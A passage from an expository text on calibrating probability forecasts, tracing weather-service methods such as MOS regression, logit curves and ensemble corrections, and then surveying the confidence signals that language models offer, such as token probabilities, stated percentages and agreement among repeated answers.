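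Professional forecasters did not all mean the same thing by "chance of rain" either. Murphy and Winkler cite a questionnaire in which many of the almost 700 forecasters who answered reported using definitions other than the official one. In an experiment in St. Louis, they asked 14 forecasters for the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. The chance for the whole area can never be lower than the highest chance at any gauge, and should usually be higher. In 685 of 770 cases the forecasters gave the same number for both, and in 59 they gave a lower chance for the whole area than for one of the gauges.

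### Choosing the predictors

The simplest correction is a table of how often it rained under each set of conditions. The French meteorologist Louis Besson made such tables for Paris in 1905 from 21 winters of observations, using pressure and wind direction. Besson estimated that adding a third variable would require about ten times as much data for the same precision. Regression avoids this problem by assuming that each variable contributes a fixed amount:

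Y = a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + a_kX_k

Here *Y* is the forecast, the *X*s are the predictors and the *a*s are coefficients, which the computer sets to minimize the mean squared error over the record.

A model produces hundreds of possible predictors, counting each variable at each height and time. Glahn's team chose among them by forward selection. The program tested each candidate alone and kept the one that explained the most variation in the outcome. It then tested each remaining candidate together with those already chosen, adding the one that explained the most additional variation, until it reached a set number of predictors or no candidate improved the fit enough.

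A program like this can always fit old data better by adding another predictor, so the stopping point matters. The laboratory chose it by comparing equations of different lengths on data kept out of the fit. By 1973 those comparisons favoured 12 terms for rain and 10 for temperature. The usual rule at the time was to stop when a new predictor failed a test of statistical significance, but Glahn advised against it because weather data break the test's assumptions, such as that successive days are independent.

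For rain, the candidate predictors included the model's humidity forecasts for several different times, because the model often mistimed weather systems. The laboratory also averaged each field over 5 to 25 neighbouring grid points, with more averaging at longer lead times. Later it added the time of year as a candidate predictor. It pooled stations within a region to fit the rain equations, and fitted separate equations for the warm and cool halves of the year.

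Forward selection could still produce unsound equations. In 1979 one of the developers noticed that some of the wind equations had coefficients that made no physical sense. When two predictors carried nearly the same information, the program had sometimes given one a large coefficient of the wrong sign and offset it with an equally unreasonable coefficient on the other. The forecasts looked normal as long as the two predictors moved together. After that, the laboratory avoided such pairs and required a predictor to explain more before it could enter an equation.

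NOAA's weather service still describes its method as multiple linear regression with forward selection. According to Glahn (2014), in *A Non-Symmetric Logit Model and Grouped Predictand Category Development*, the early equations typically had 10 to 12 predictors because the weather models were poor and no single variable could make up for that.

### Regression on a 0/1 outcome

Regression can estimate the probability of rain even though each recorded outcome is either 0 (no rain) or 1 (rain). For such outcomes, the mean squared error is the Brier score. Among days with identical predictors, this score is lowest when the forecast equals the share of those days with rain.

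In the first rain equations every predictor was also 0 or 1, depending on whether a model variable exceeded some cutoff. The statistician Robert Miller had named this variant "regression estimation of event probabilities" in 1964. An invented equation of this kind might be

P = 0.05 + 0.30 × (humid) + 0.45 × (model predicts rain) + 0.25 × (rising air) − 0.10 × (wind from a dry direction),

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. On a day with humid, rising air, predicted rain and no dry wind, the equation gives a probability of 1.05. On a day with only the dry wind, it gives −0.05.

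These impossible values come from assuming that each predictor contributes a fixed amount. Humid air may raise the chance of rain by 30 percentage points on an average day, but it can't when rain is already 90% likely. A forecaster can reset 1.05 to 1, but that means forecasting certain rain when rain is only very likely, and a single dry day after such a forecast would make the log loss infinite.

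For cloud cover, the laboratory fitted four such equations, one each for clear, scattered, broken and overcast skies. Because all four used the same predictors, their probabilities always added up to 1, although any one of them could be negative.

### The logit curve of 1972

In November 1972 the service introduced a different formula for the chance that precipitation, if any fell, would be snow or sleet:

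P = 1 / (1 + exp(a + bX))

The result is an S-shaped curve that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. *X* is a model forecast, such as the temperature about 1.5 km up. The probability is 50% where *X* = −a/b, and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls as the air gets warmer.

If *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, with *X* in °C, the chance of frozen precipitation is 99.99% at −10 °C, 88% at −3 °C, 50% at −1 °C and 12% at 1 °C. A further drop of one degree raises the probability by 23 percentage points at −1 °C but hardly at all at −10 °C, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

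Glahn and a colleague, Joseph Bocchieri, found *a* and *b* by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that made the recorded outcomes most probable. For 0/1 outcomes, this is the same as minimising log loss on the record.

Meteorologists first fitted a curve relating the model's forecast to the chance of snow rather than rain, separately at each of the roughly 186 stations with enough reports. This gave the model value at which rain and snow were equally likely at that station. They then measured each forecast by its distance from that value, and fitted a second curve of the same form that combined several such distances with the station's elevation and the time of year. A single equation could then serve both a coastal city and a mountain town, even though rain turned to snow at different predicted temperatures in each.

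In later tests on frozen precipitation, the logit curve was more accurate than linear regression. But the logit program could not choose predictors, so the developers used linear regression to shortlist them. For the probability of rain, the service kept linear regression in most of the country but adopted the logit curve in Alaska in 1977.

The computer scientist John Platt proposed Platt scaling in 1999 to turn a classifier's scores into probabilities. It has the same form as the one-variable curve, and AI researchers now use it to correct the confidence of language models.

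### Tests against human forecasters

Glahn and Lowry tested their first rain equations on new forecasts from July 1968 to June 1969. Before each half-year season they refitted the equations with data from the season just finished, so they never tested the equations on data used to fit them. They compared the resulting probabilities with those that local forecasters had issued at 11 weather service offices. Dallavalle reports that the MOS probabilities had the better Brier score and were also more reliable. In May 1969, forecasters at the national centre started to issue their own rain probabilities for the same period of the day, and MOS did better than those too.

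The service sent out the first MOS rain probabilities, for the eastern United States, in February 1969, before it had the full results. In January 1972 a nationwide MOS chart replaced the one the national centre's forecasters had drawn up by judgement. Local forecasters still wrote the public forecast, using the MOS figures as guidance.

The MOS equations beat forecasters on the probability of rain, but results for other kinds of weather were mixed. In a two-month comparison at ten stations, MOS wind speeds were more accurate than the official aviation forecasts, and its wind directions were about as good. In tests from 1969 to 1971, the official forecasts of maximum temperature were more accurate than MOS. The tests covered few stations, and the temperature equations had monthly biases that the developers could only partly remove.

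### From probabilities to yes or no

Pilots and newspaper readers often wanted a plain statement, such as "snow" or "overcast". Always naming the most probable category would give them one, but it would almost never predict rare events. In one of Glahn's early experiments with cloud height at Washington's airport, the lowest category, which matters most to aircraft, was never the most probable.

Suppose low cloud closes an airport on 50 of 1,000 mornings. A calibrated forecast gives a 40% chance of low cloud on 50 mornings, and it occurs on 20 of them. On the other 950 mornings the chance is about 3%, which accounts for the remaining 30 closures. If the service predicts low cloud only when the chance is at least 50%, it never predicts it and is right on 950 mornings. If it lowers the threshold to 35%, it predicts low cloud 50 times and is right on only 940 mornings, but it warns of 20 closures.

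The percentage of correct forecasts favours the useless rule here, so the laboratory used other measures. One was the bias, the number of times the service predicted an event divided by the number of times it happened. In the example, the lower threshold has a bias of exactly 1. Another was the threat score,

hits / (events predicted + events observed − hits),

which ignores the many easy cases where nothing was predicted and nothing happened. It is 0 with the higher threshold and 20 / (50 + 50 − 20) = 0.25 with the lower one. For freezing rain and snow, the service in 1978 chose the thresholds that gave the best threat score while keeping the bias between 1.0 and 1.3, so it accepted some overprediction of dangerous weather.

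For clouds, an early version multiplied the four probabilities by fixed factors before picking the largest: 0.84 for clear, 1.20 for scattered, 1.04 for broken and 0.94 for overcast. If clear skies had a probability of 0.35 and scattered cloud 0.30, the adjusted values were 0.29 and 0.36, so the forecast was "scattered" rather than "clear". The adjusted values are no longer calibrated and are used only to choose the forecast category.

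Glahn had argued in the early 1960s that the right threshold depends on what each mistake costs the user, as in the cost-loss rule. But the service had thousands of users and rarely knew their costs, so it compromised by keeping the bias near 1. A user who has the probability can do better by applying their own threshold.

### How well calibrated the published probabilities became

By the 1970s, American forecasters were doing much better than the one whose rain forecasts Brier tabulated in 1950. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from official forecasts and experiments that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature. A later analysis of official rain forecasts, *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, also found them relatively well calibrated, but somewhat lacking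 in resolution and sharpness.

The largest of these checks, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, found less favorable results. Bickel, Floehr and Kim collected about 986,000 rain probabilities from the weather service's public website between November 2008 and October 2009 and matched them with nearby stations.

| Days ahead | Average stated probability | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
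| 1 | 20.0% | 23.0% |
| 2 | 18.6% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 22.9% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 22.8% |

One-day-ahead forecasts of 10%, 20% and 90% were well calibrated, and those of 30% nearly so. Rain was more frequent than forecast at probabilities from 40% to 80%, and less frequent at 100%.

Two features of the study make the forecasts look worse than they were. First, outside the western states the website left out probabilities of 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%. This lowered the average forecast by at most ten points, so it cannot explain the whole 13-point gap at four days. Second, the calibration test was strict. With 10,000 forecasts of 50%, for example, it would count any observed frequency below 48.7% or above 51.3% as miscalibrated, although few people would notice an error of two points.

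Despite these faults, the forecasts were still quite informative. Their Brier skill score against the base rate fell from 42% at one day ahead to 27% at three days. Rain fell in 23% of cases, so always forecasting the base rate gives a Brier score of 0.177, and a skill of 42% corresponds to a score of about 0.103. Bickel and colleagues cite an overall skill of about 31% that Murphy and Winkler found in 1977, but the mix of lead times was probably different.

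### What human forecasters added

Forecasters had statistical guidance when they set the official probabilities of 2008–09, so we can't tell how much came from the equations and how much from the people. A rough separation is possible for The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster in the same study, because its forecasters adjusted the computer guidance for the first six days of the forecast and rarely changed it after that.

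Bickel and colleagues found that forecasts for the first six days were much better and concluded that the forecasters added considerable skill. Some of that difference would exist without human help, because weather is easier to predict at short range. Still, the computer guidance for days eight and nine was poor. Its average forecast was within two points of the observed frequency of rain, but its skill was negative, so a user would have done better with the base rate.

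The forecasters also introduced errors of their own. The Weather Channel's one-day probabilities of 20% and below were badly calibrated and had negative skill, and Bickel and colleagues attributed the bias in this range to human intervention. The company also avoided stating a 50% chance of rain because it believed viewers would take the number as an admission of ignorance. Bickel and colleagues judged that this policy significantly reduced the quality of the forecasts.

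## How the spread of an ensemble is corrected

The MOS equations of the 1970s corrected a single run of a weather model. An ensemble also has a spread, and forecasts tend to be less accurate on days when its members differ more. A correction for an ensemble therefore has to adjust both the centre of the forecast, which may be too warm or too cold, and its spread.

### Why a share of members is not yet a probability

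The simplest way to get a probability from an ensemble is to take the fraction of members that predict the event. Wilks and Hamill, in *Comparison of Ensemble-MOS Methods Using GFS Reforecasts*, call this "democratic voting". With 50 members the probability moves in steps of 2%, so even a perfect ensemble would usually give a probability of zero to an event with a real chance of 1%. More seriously, the members share the model's faults, so if the model is too cold in clear weather, all 50 will tend to be too cold. Adding members doesn't remove a shared error, just as asking a language model the same question many times doesn't remove an error that recurs in all its answers.

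Meteorologists check an ensemble with a rank histogram, which plots how often the observation took each place among the sorted members. The bars are level if the observation behaves like one more member. According to Kocsis and Baran, a U shape means that the ensemble is too narrow, so the observation falls outside it too often; a hump in the middle means that it is too wide; and a slope means that it is biased. An ensemble that is too warm in half the cases and too cold in the other half also produces a U shape, so the shape alone doesn't show that an ensemble is too narrow.

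In *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues plotted these histograms for a five-member ensemble at the University of Washington. The ensemble ran one weather model from the starting states of several forecasting centres. The range of the five members should have contained four-sixths of the observations, or 66.7%. For temperature two days ahead, it contained 29%. The other 71% fell outside the range, where counting members gives a probability of zero.

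### Ensemble MOS

In 2005, using the same ensemble, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, extended MOS to the spread. Their method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), forecasts a normal distribution, or bell curve, with

mean = a + b × (ensemble mean)

variance = c + d × (ensemble variance).

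The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The first line is ordinary MOS, in which *a* and *b* remove the bias. In the second line, *c* is the uncertainty that remains when all members agree, and *d* sets how much the forecast widens when they disagree. Ordinary regression uses the same variance every day and so ignores the spread. If the spread is unrelated to the error, the fit sets *d* close to zero and EMOS becomes ordinary regression.

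These formulas suit ensembles whose members differ only by random changes, such as ECMWF's. The members of the Washington ensemble came from different centres, so Gneiting and colleagues gave each its own weight in the mean. Using the plain ensemble mean instead made the scores up to 7% worse.

Suppose an ensemble's temperature forecasts for tomorrow afternoon have a mean of 22 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the fit on past forecasts gave *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.95, *c* = 2.2 and *d* = 1.8. Then

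mean = 0.6 + 0.95 × 22 = 21.5 °C

variance = 2.2 + 1.8 × 1² = 4.0,

so the corrected standard deviation is 2 °C. A threshold of 25 °C lies three standard deviations above the raw mean but only 1.75 above the corrected one. The normal distribution then gives these probabilities:

| Event | Raw (mean 22, s.d. 1) | Corrected (mean 21.5, s.d. 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20 °C | 98% | 77% |
| Above 22 °C | 50% | 40% |
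| Above 25 °C | 0.1% | 4% |

The correction lowers the mean by half a degree, but the chance of more than 25 °C rises about thirtyfold. Shifting the mean alone would have cut that chance to 0.02%, so the increase comes entirely from the wider spread. If the ensemble mean were the same but the raw standard deviation were 2 °C, the corrected standard deviation would be 3.1 °C and the chance would be 13%.

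To find the four coefficients, a computer searches for the values with the lowest average CRPS, the score for whole distributions, over past forecasts. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score for an observation *y* has an exact formula:

CRPS = σ × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where z = (y − μ)/σ.

Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve below *z*, and φ(z) is the curve's height there. If the temperature in the example is 22 °C, the raw forecast scores better than the corrected one (0.23 °C against 0.52 °C) because it was sharp and right. If the temperature is 19 °C, the scores are 2.44 °C for the raw forecast and 1.57 °C for the corrected one. The fit balances such cases across the record, so it widens the forecasts only as far as past errors justify.

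Statisticians more often fit distributions by maximum likelihood, which minimises the log score. That score grows with the square of the error, so a few very bad forecasts can make the fitted distribution too wide. When Gneiting and colleagues tried both methods, temperature ranges that should have contained 66.7% of observations contained 72.7% with maximum likelihood and 68.6% when the CRPS was minimised.

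They refitted the coefficients for each day's forecasts on the 40 most recent days of data. With fewer than 30 days the pressure forecasts were too narrow, and with more than 45 they slowly got worse, presumably because the model's biases change with the seasons. Their results for two-day forecasts in spring 2000 were:

| Forecast | Observations in the 66.7% range | Average width of range | CRPS |
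|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature: raw ensemble | 28.7% | 2.6 °C | 2.07 °C |
| Temperature: members' biases removed | 31.1% | 2.4 °C | 1.89 °C |
| Temperature: EMOS | 68.6% | 5.4 °C | 1.61 °C |
| Pressure: raw ensemble | 53.9% | 3.9 mb | 1.61 mb |
| Pressure: members' biases removed | 40.7% | 2.8 mb | 1.66 mb |
| Pressure: EMOS | 65.9% | 4.7 mb | 1.39 mb |

Removing each member's bias was not enough, and for pressure it made the ensemble worse because it pulled the members closer together. EMOS can narrow the range as well as widen it, and in 28% of the pressure forecasts its range was narrower than that of the raw ensemble. The test covered only 39 days in one region, where stations share much of their weather, so the thousands of observations provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would.

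ECMWF later tried several corrections on its own ensemble, and EMOS gave the best results for every weather variable. Wilks and Hamill found that its advantage depends on the length of the record. At 19 American stations, a simpler regression that ignored the spread worked better than full EMOS when given one year of past forecasts. Only longer records had enough data to make the spread useful.

A normal distribution suits temperature and pressure, but it would give some probability to wind speeds below zero. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (Baran and Lerch, 2017) reviews the alternatives. For wind, one option is to cut the curve off at zero and rescale the rest. Many days have no rain, so for rain the forecaster can use a curve that extends below zero and treat the share below zero, say 35%, as the chance of a dry day.

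### Bayesian model averaging

EMOS with a normal distribution always gives a forecast with a single peak, even when the ensemble members fall into two groups. In June 2000, two members of the Washington ensemble predicted about 11 °C for the town of Packwood, while the other three predicted 17 to 19 °C. A normal distribution centred on the average of all five would peak near 15 °C, which no member predicted.

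Raftery and colleagues instead put a separate bell curve on each member and add the curves together:

p(y) = Σ w_k × N(y; a_k + b_k f_k, σ²).

Here *f_k* is the forecast of member *k*, *a_k* and *b_k* correct its bias, and σ is the standard deviation of each curve. The weight *w_k* is the probability, estimated from recent forecasts, that member *k* is the best of the set, so the weights add up to 1. Statisticians call this approach Bayesian model averaging.

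The computer estimates the weights and σ by starting from a guess and repeating two steps until the values stop changing. First, it calculates how likely each member is to have been the best one for each past observation. Then it averages each member's probabilities to get new weights and re-estimates σ. Raftery and colleagues used the previous 25 days of data.

At Packwood, the two colder members had a combined weight of 46% and the three warmer ones 54%, so the forecast had two peaks. The observed temperature, 19.5 °C, was above all five members' forecasts but within the corrected 90% range. One member had the third-smallest error but a weight of only 3%, because its forecasts were almost the same as a more accurate member's (their correlation was 0.98). The university dropped the less accurate of the two from the ensemble that August.

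The method also accounts for a puzzle about ensembles, whose spread often rises and falls with the error but is still too small. The variance of the combined forecast has two parts:

total variance = variance between members + variance around the best member.

The ensemble's spread covers only the first part.

On the Washington temperature forecasts, the corrected 90% ranges contained 90.0% of observations. They were 9.6 °C wide on average, compared with 28.3 °C for ranges based on climatology. The CRPS was 1.62 °C, almost the same as EMOS's 1.61 °C. Most of the forecasts had only one peak, so allowing for a second made little difference on average.

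### Forests and neural networks

EMOS and Bayesian model averaging, as described so far, use only forecasts of the variable they correct. Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, tested methods that can also use many other variables. They used these methods to correct ECMWF's two-day temperature forecasts for 2016 at 499 German stations.

One method was the quantile regression forest, which assumes no particular shape for the distribution. It builds a decision tree by splitting the record in two, for example by predicted sunshine, at the threshold that makes the temperatures within each part most alike. It keeps splitting the parts until it has small groups of similar days. To make a forecast, it finds the group that matches the new day and uses the temperatures observed on those past days as the distribution. A forest averages the results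 of many trees, each built from a random sample of the record. Because the method only reuses past observations, it cannot predict a temperature higher than any in its record.

Their neural network still forecasts a normal distribution, and they fitted it by minimising the CRPS, as before. But it calculates the mean and standard deviation from 42 predictors, including the station's altitude and forecasts of cloud, sunshine and soil moisture. It also learns two numbers for each station that describe local peculiarities. A layer of intermediate calculations lets the effect of one predictor depend on the value of another, which linear formulas do not allow.

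| Correction | CRPS, fitted on 2015 | CRPS, fitted on 2007–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.16 °C | 1.16 °C |
| EMOS, same coefficients everywhere | 1.01 °C | 1.00 °C |
| EMOS, fitted for each station | 0.90 °C | 0.90 °C |
| EMOS for each station, with extra predictors | 0.85 °C | 0.80 °C |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.95 °C | 0.81 °C |
| Neural network | 0.82 °C | 0.78 °C |

The best network lowered the CRPS by a third, but EMOS, with only four coefficients per station, achieved more than two-thirds of that reduction. EMOS needed only one year of data, while the forest and the network improved with nine. The network was the best method at about three-quarters of the stations. On the coast, methods fitted separately for each station often did better, particularly with only one year of data.

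When Rasp and Lerch gave a network only the temperature forecasts, the added flexibility of an intermediate layer brought no improvement over linear formulas. The gain came from the extra predictors and the information about each station.

Primo, Schulz and colleagues (2024) write in *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* that weather services had put hardly any of the new machine-learning methods into operation. The German Weather Service's test system for ensembles still used linear and logistic regression, with about 300 predictors. It had to produce around 150 kinds of forecast, while research studies often correct just one.

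### Why extra predictors raise resolution

Correcting a single number can improve only the reliability term of the Brier score, so any gain in resolution has to come from additional predictors.

Suppose the corrected chance of more than 22 °C is 40% on a large set of days, and the temperature does exceed 22 °C on 40% of them. The forecasts are calibrated, and their Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Now suppose the model forecasts cloud on half of these days. The temperature exceeds 22 °C on 20% of the cloudy days and on 60% of the clear ones. A correction that includes cloud can state 20% and 60%, and the Brier score falls to

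½ × (0.2 × 0.8) + ½ × (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.20.

The reliability term is zero both times, so the whole improvement of 0.04 comes from higher resolution. This improvement equals the grouping loss of the forecasts that ignored cloud.

EMOS has a similar advantage over counting members. Ensembles centred on 22 °C and 12 °C may both have no members above 25 °C, so counting gives a 0% chance of exceeding that temperature on either day. EMOS uses the ensemble mean and gives 4% for the warmer day and practically zero for the colder one.

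### Forecasts from machine-learned weather models

The spread of ECMWF's machine-learning ensemble is often wrong at weather stations, even though its developers trained it to minimise the CRPS. In the wind forecasts Kocsis and Baran studied, both the machine-learned and the physics-based ensemble had strongly U-shaped rank histograms. Both also had a worse CRPS than a simple forecast made from the last 50 wind observations at each station. After correction, both were significantly better than that simple forecast up to 11 days ahead. The machine-learned ensemble's CRPS had been about 4% worse than the physics-based one's, but after EMOS the difference was significant only for the first four days and on day 15. The corrected histograms were much flatter, but not level.

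These results and ECMWF's warning that the same ensemble's spread is too wide for a range of variables can both be true. The ensemble's grid points are about 30 km apart, too far to capture the nearby hills and buildings that also affect wind at a station. A spread that is wide enough for the average wind over a grid square can therefore be too narrow for the wind at a single station.

For temperature, correction helped machine-learned and physics-based forecasts about equally. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, fitted EMOS to forecasts for British stations from October 2024 and tested it on the next three months. EMOS improved ECMWF's machine-learned ensemble and the Met Office's global physics-based one by similar amounts at every lead time. In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence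 weather forecasts* (2025), Australia's Bureau of Meteorology applied its existing correction system, unchanged, to single forecasts from ECMWF's machine-learned model, and they improved about as much as traditional forecasts did.

These corrections need past observations from the place being forecast. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) therefore tests neural networks that correct ECMWF's physics-based and machine-learned forecasts for places without such observations.

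A weather service can also combine the two types of model. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues averaged the probabilities from different ensembles and found that the blends beat the best single ensemble. They show that a blend's CRPS equals the weighted average of the component ensembles' scores minus a term that grows with the disagreement between them. For two-day forecasts, this term lowered the score by about 12% when they combined the Met Office's regional ensemble with ECMWF's machine-learned one. It lowered the score by only about 9% when they combined ECMWF's two ensembles, probably because the machine-learned model was trained on data that ECMWF's physics-based model helped to produce.

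Blending raised resolution as well, much as an extra predictor does. But averaging calibrated forecasts doesn't necessarily give a calibrated one, partly because it tends to widen the distribution. Correcting the blend after correcting its parts improved the score further. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues chose the weights for their main blends using scores from the test months, so those blends may do slightly worse in practice than they did in the test.

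### Improving the ensemble itself

Correction can make an ensemble's probabilities right on average without fixing the model. Hamill (2011), in *Addressing model uncertainty through statistical post-processing using reforecasts*, argues that services should ideally "get the right answer for the right reason". Their ensembles would represent uncertainty in the starting state and the model's approximate formulas well enough that the raw forecasts were unbiased and had the right spread without correction.

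One argument for this is that a correction can't supply information about uncertainty that the ensemble lacks. In Rasp and Lerch's data, the raw spread was only about half the size of the error, and its correlation with the error was 0.15. The corrections almost doubled the spread, mostly by adding to it rather than scaling it up. That gave the right width on average but did little to show which days were the uncertain ones, which a better ensemble could do.

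Forecasts of rare events are also hard to correct. Hamill notes that if the model predicts 50 mm of rain, its error in last week's forecast of 1 mm is unlikely to help. The service needs past forecasts of similarly heavy rain and may have few of them. EMOS also corrects each place separately, which does not preserve the pattern of rain from place to place. A river forecaster needs that pattern to judge how likely heavy rain is across a whole valley at once.

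Correction can reduce sharpness. Hamill found that correcting ECMWF's ensemble made its 2010 forecasts of rain over the United States more reliable but less sharp. A blend of uncorrected ensembles from four centres was about as skilful as the corrected ECMWF ensemble, and was sharper but not quite as reliable.

Services correct their forecasts anyway, because improving a model takes years and users need good probabilities in the meantime. Correction can also add local detail that a model's grid cannot represent. Hamill's example is a storm in California around New Year 1997, forecast by a model with grid points about 250 km apart. The raw forecast missed the difference between the wet mountain ranges and the drier valley between them, and correction restored some of it. Vannitsem and colleagues conclude that correction still benefits users however sophisticated the model is. The mean and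 spread of a better ensemble also give the correction more information to use.

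## What a language model offers as raw confidence

Weather services start their corrections from a model's output, such as its predicted humidity or the mean and spread of an ensemble. For a language model, researchers use five main signals:

| Signal | What the user needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | None |
| Probability of "true" | Token probabilities | One short extra run |
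| Classifier on internal activations | The model's weights and a set of graded answers | Very little once trained |
| Stated percentage | Text output | A few extra tokens |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Text output | Several extra answers |

Companies that sell access to closed models often withhold token probabilities, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues note in *ConfidenceBench* (2026). Outsiders then have only the last two signals.

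### Token probabilities and the probability of "true"

On a multiple-choice question, the network computes a score *z* for each possible next token. A program takes the scores for the four letters and converts them into probabilities:

P(A) = exp(z_A) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)].

If the scores are 5, 3, 2 and 2, A gets a probability of 81%. If post-training doubled all four scores, the answer would still be A, but its probability would be 98%.

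Post-training has a similar effect in practice. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a post-trained Llama model with its base version in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*. A network computes its output in successive layers, and researchers can read a provisional answer from each. When both versions chose the same answer, their layers hardly differed, but the post-trained version gave that answer a higher final probability. When they chose different answers, they diverged sharply at one intermediate layer. Across three post-trained models, the expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice questions ranged from 11 to 24 percentage points.

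A program can average the probabilities of the tokens in a free-text answer. This average depends on the wording, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability of the same answer. It is also too high for models that reason in writing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so its final answer mostly repeats what it has already written.

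A model can even assign higher probabilities to its wrong answers than to its right ones. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without written reasoning. In the 8-billion-parameter model, right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones with reasoning off, but lower probabilities with reasoning on.

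One can ask the model whether a proposed answer is correct and read the probability it assigns to "true". This avoids the problem of wording, because the judgement is a single token however long the answer is. But the same network produces both the answer and the judgement, so if it has learned something false, it may well rate its own mistake as true.

### A classifier on internal activations

Each layer of the network also produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can store the final layer's activations *φ* for a batch of graded answers and fit a weight *θ* to each number:

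P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·φ)).

A classifier that takes a language model's activations as input uses the same logit curve that the American weather service used for snow, but with thousands of predictors instead of one. Damani and colleagues cite work showing that activations contain information about errors that is missing from the output. The classifier can therefore add resolution, as extra weather variables do.

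Unlike the other signals, a trained classifier needs a graded record from the start, and training fits its weights to the kinds of question in that record. When Damani and colleagues moved such a classifier to unfamiliar tasks, its expected calibration error (ECE) nearly quadrupled.

### A stated percentage

The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 four-option questions, kept them private so that no model could have trained on them, and asked 15 models for an answer and a probability. Some questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would give a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

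Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, where lower is better. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing at 25%, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. More reasoning helped GPT-5 only up to a point, as it scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

The type of question can affect calibration more than the choice of model does. *BAS* tested 12 models and found an ECE of 3 to 14 points on medical multiple-choice questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard, the same models had an ECE of 49 to 84 points.

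The wording of the request also affects the confidence a model reports. *BAS* rates confidence by how well it helps a user decide whether to accept an answer. A right answer with confidence *s* earns *s* points, a wrong one earns *s* + ln(1 − *s*), and declining to answer earns zero. A wrong answer at 0.99 loses 3.6 points. When researchers asked Llama 3.3 for an answer and a confidence together, it averaged −2.97 on SimpleQA. When they asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and took the most probable, the average rose to −0.25, with little change in accuracy. Asking for the confidence in a separate step reduced ECE but had mixed effects on this score.

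Stated percentages also cluster at a few high values. For *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers per mathematics question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers also clustered at high values.

Some newer commercial models have the same problem. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models from six companies 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. When the models had only the relevant documents, the results for two of them were:

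| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 90–100 | 123 | 98.5 | 83% |
| Fable 5 | 90–100 | 97 | 94.5 | 95% |
| Fable 5 | 80–89 | 20 | 86.2 | 65% |

GPT-5.6-sol put every answer in the top confidence range. Fable 5 was close to calibrated in that range but overconfident between 80% and 89%. The real gaps between confidence and accuracy are probably smaller, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers over their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". The test is also small.

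Models can also estimate their chances before they attempt a problem. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. For the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average estimate was 62%, but it settled nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas a constant forecast of 10% would have scored 0.093.

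The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. But several of the nine successes used the same argument on linked problems, so the evidence for the ranking comes from fewer than nine independent cases.

### Agreement among repeated answers

A program normally picks each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. If a user asks 50 times and 34 answers agree, the raw confidence is 34/50, or 68%. The user needs only the text of the answers but must pay for all 50. Chance alone typically moves the share by about 7 percentage points with 50 answers and 16 points with eight. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) presents a method to reduce the cost by learning to predict agreement from two answers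 per question.

Before counting, the program has to group answers that mean the same thing. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra". Counted as strings, these are three different answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, had a second language model reduce each reply to a short answer and put equivalent ones together. For most mathematics answers, a simple program extracted the final result and standardised its format. The confidence in a meaning *k* is then the total probability of all the wordings that express it:

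P(k | question) = Σ P(z | question), summed over every wording *z* that means *k*.

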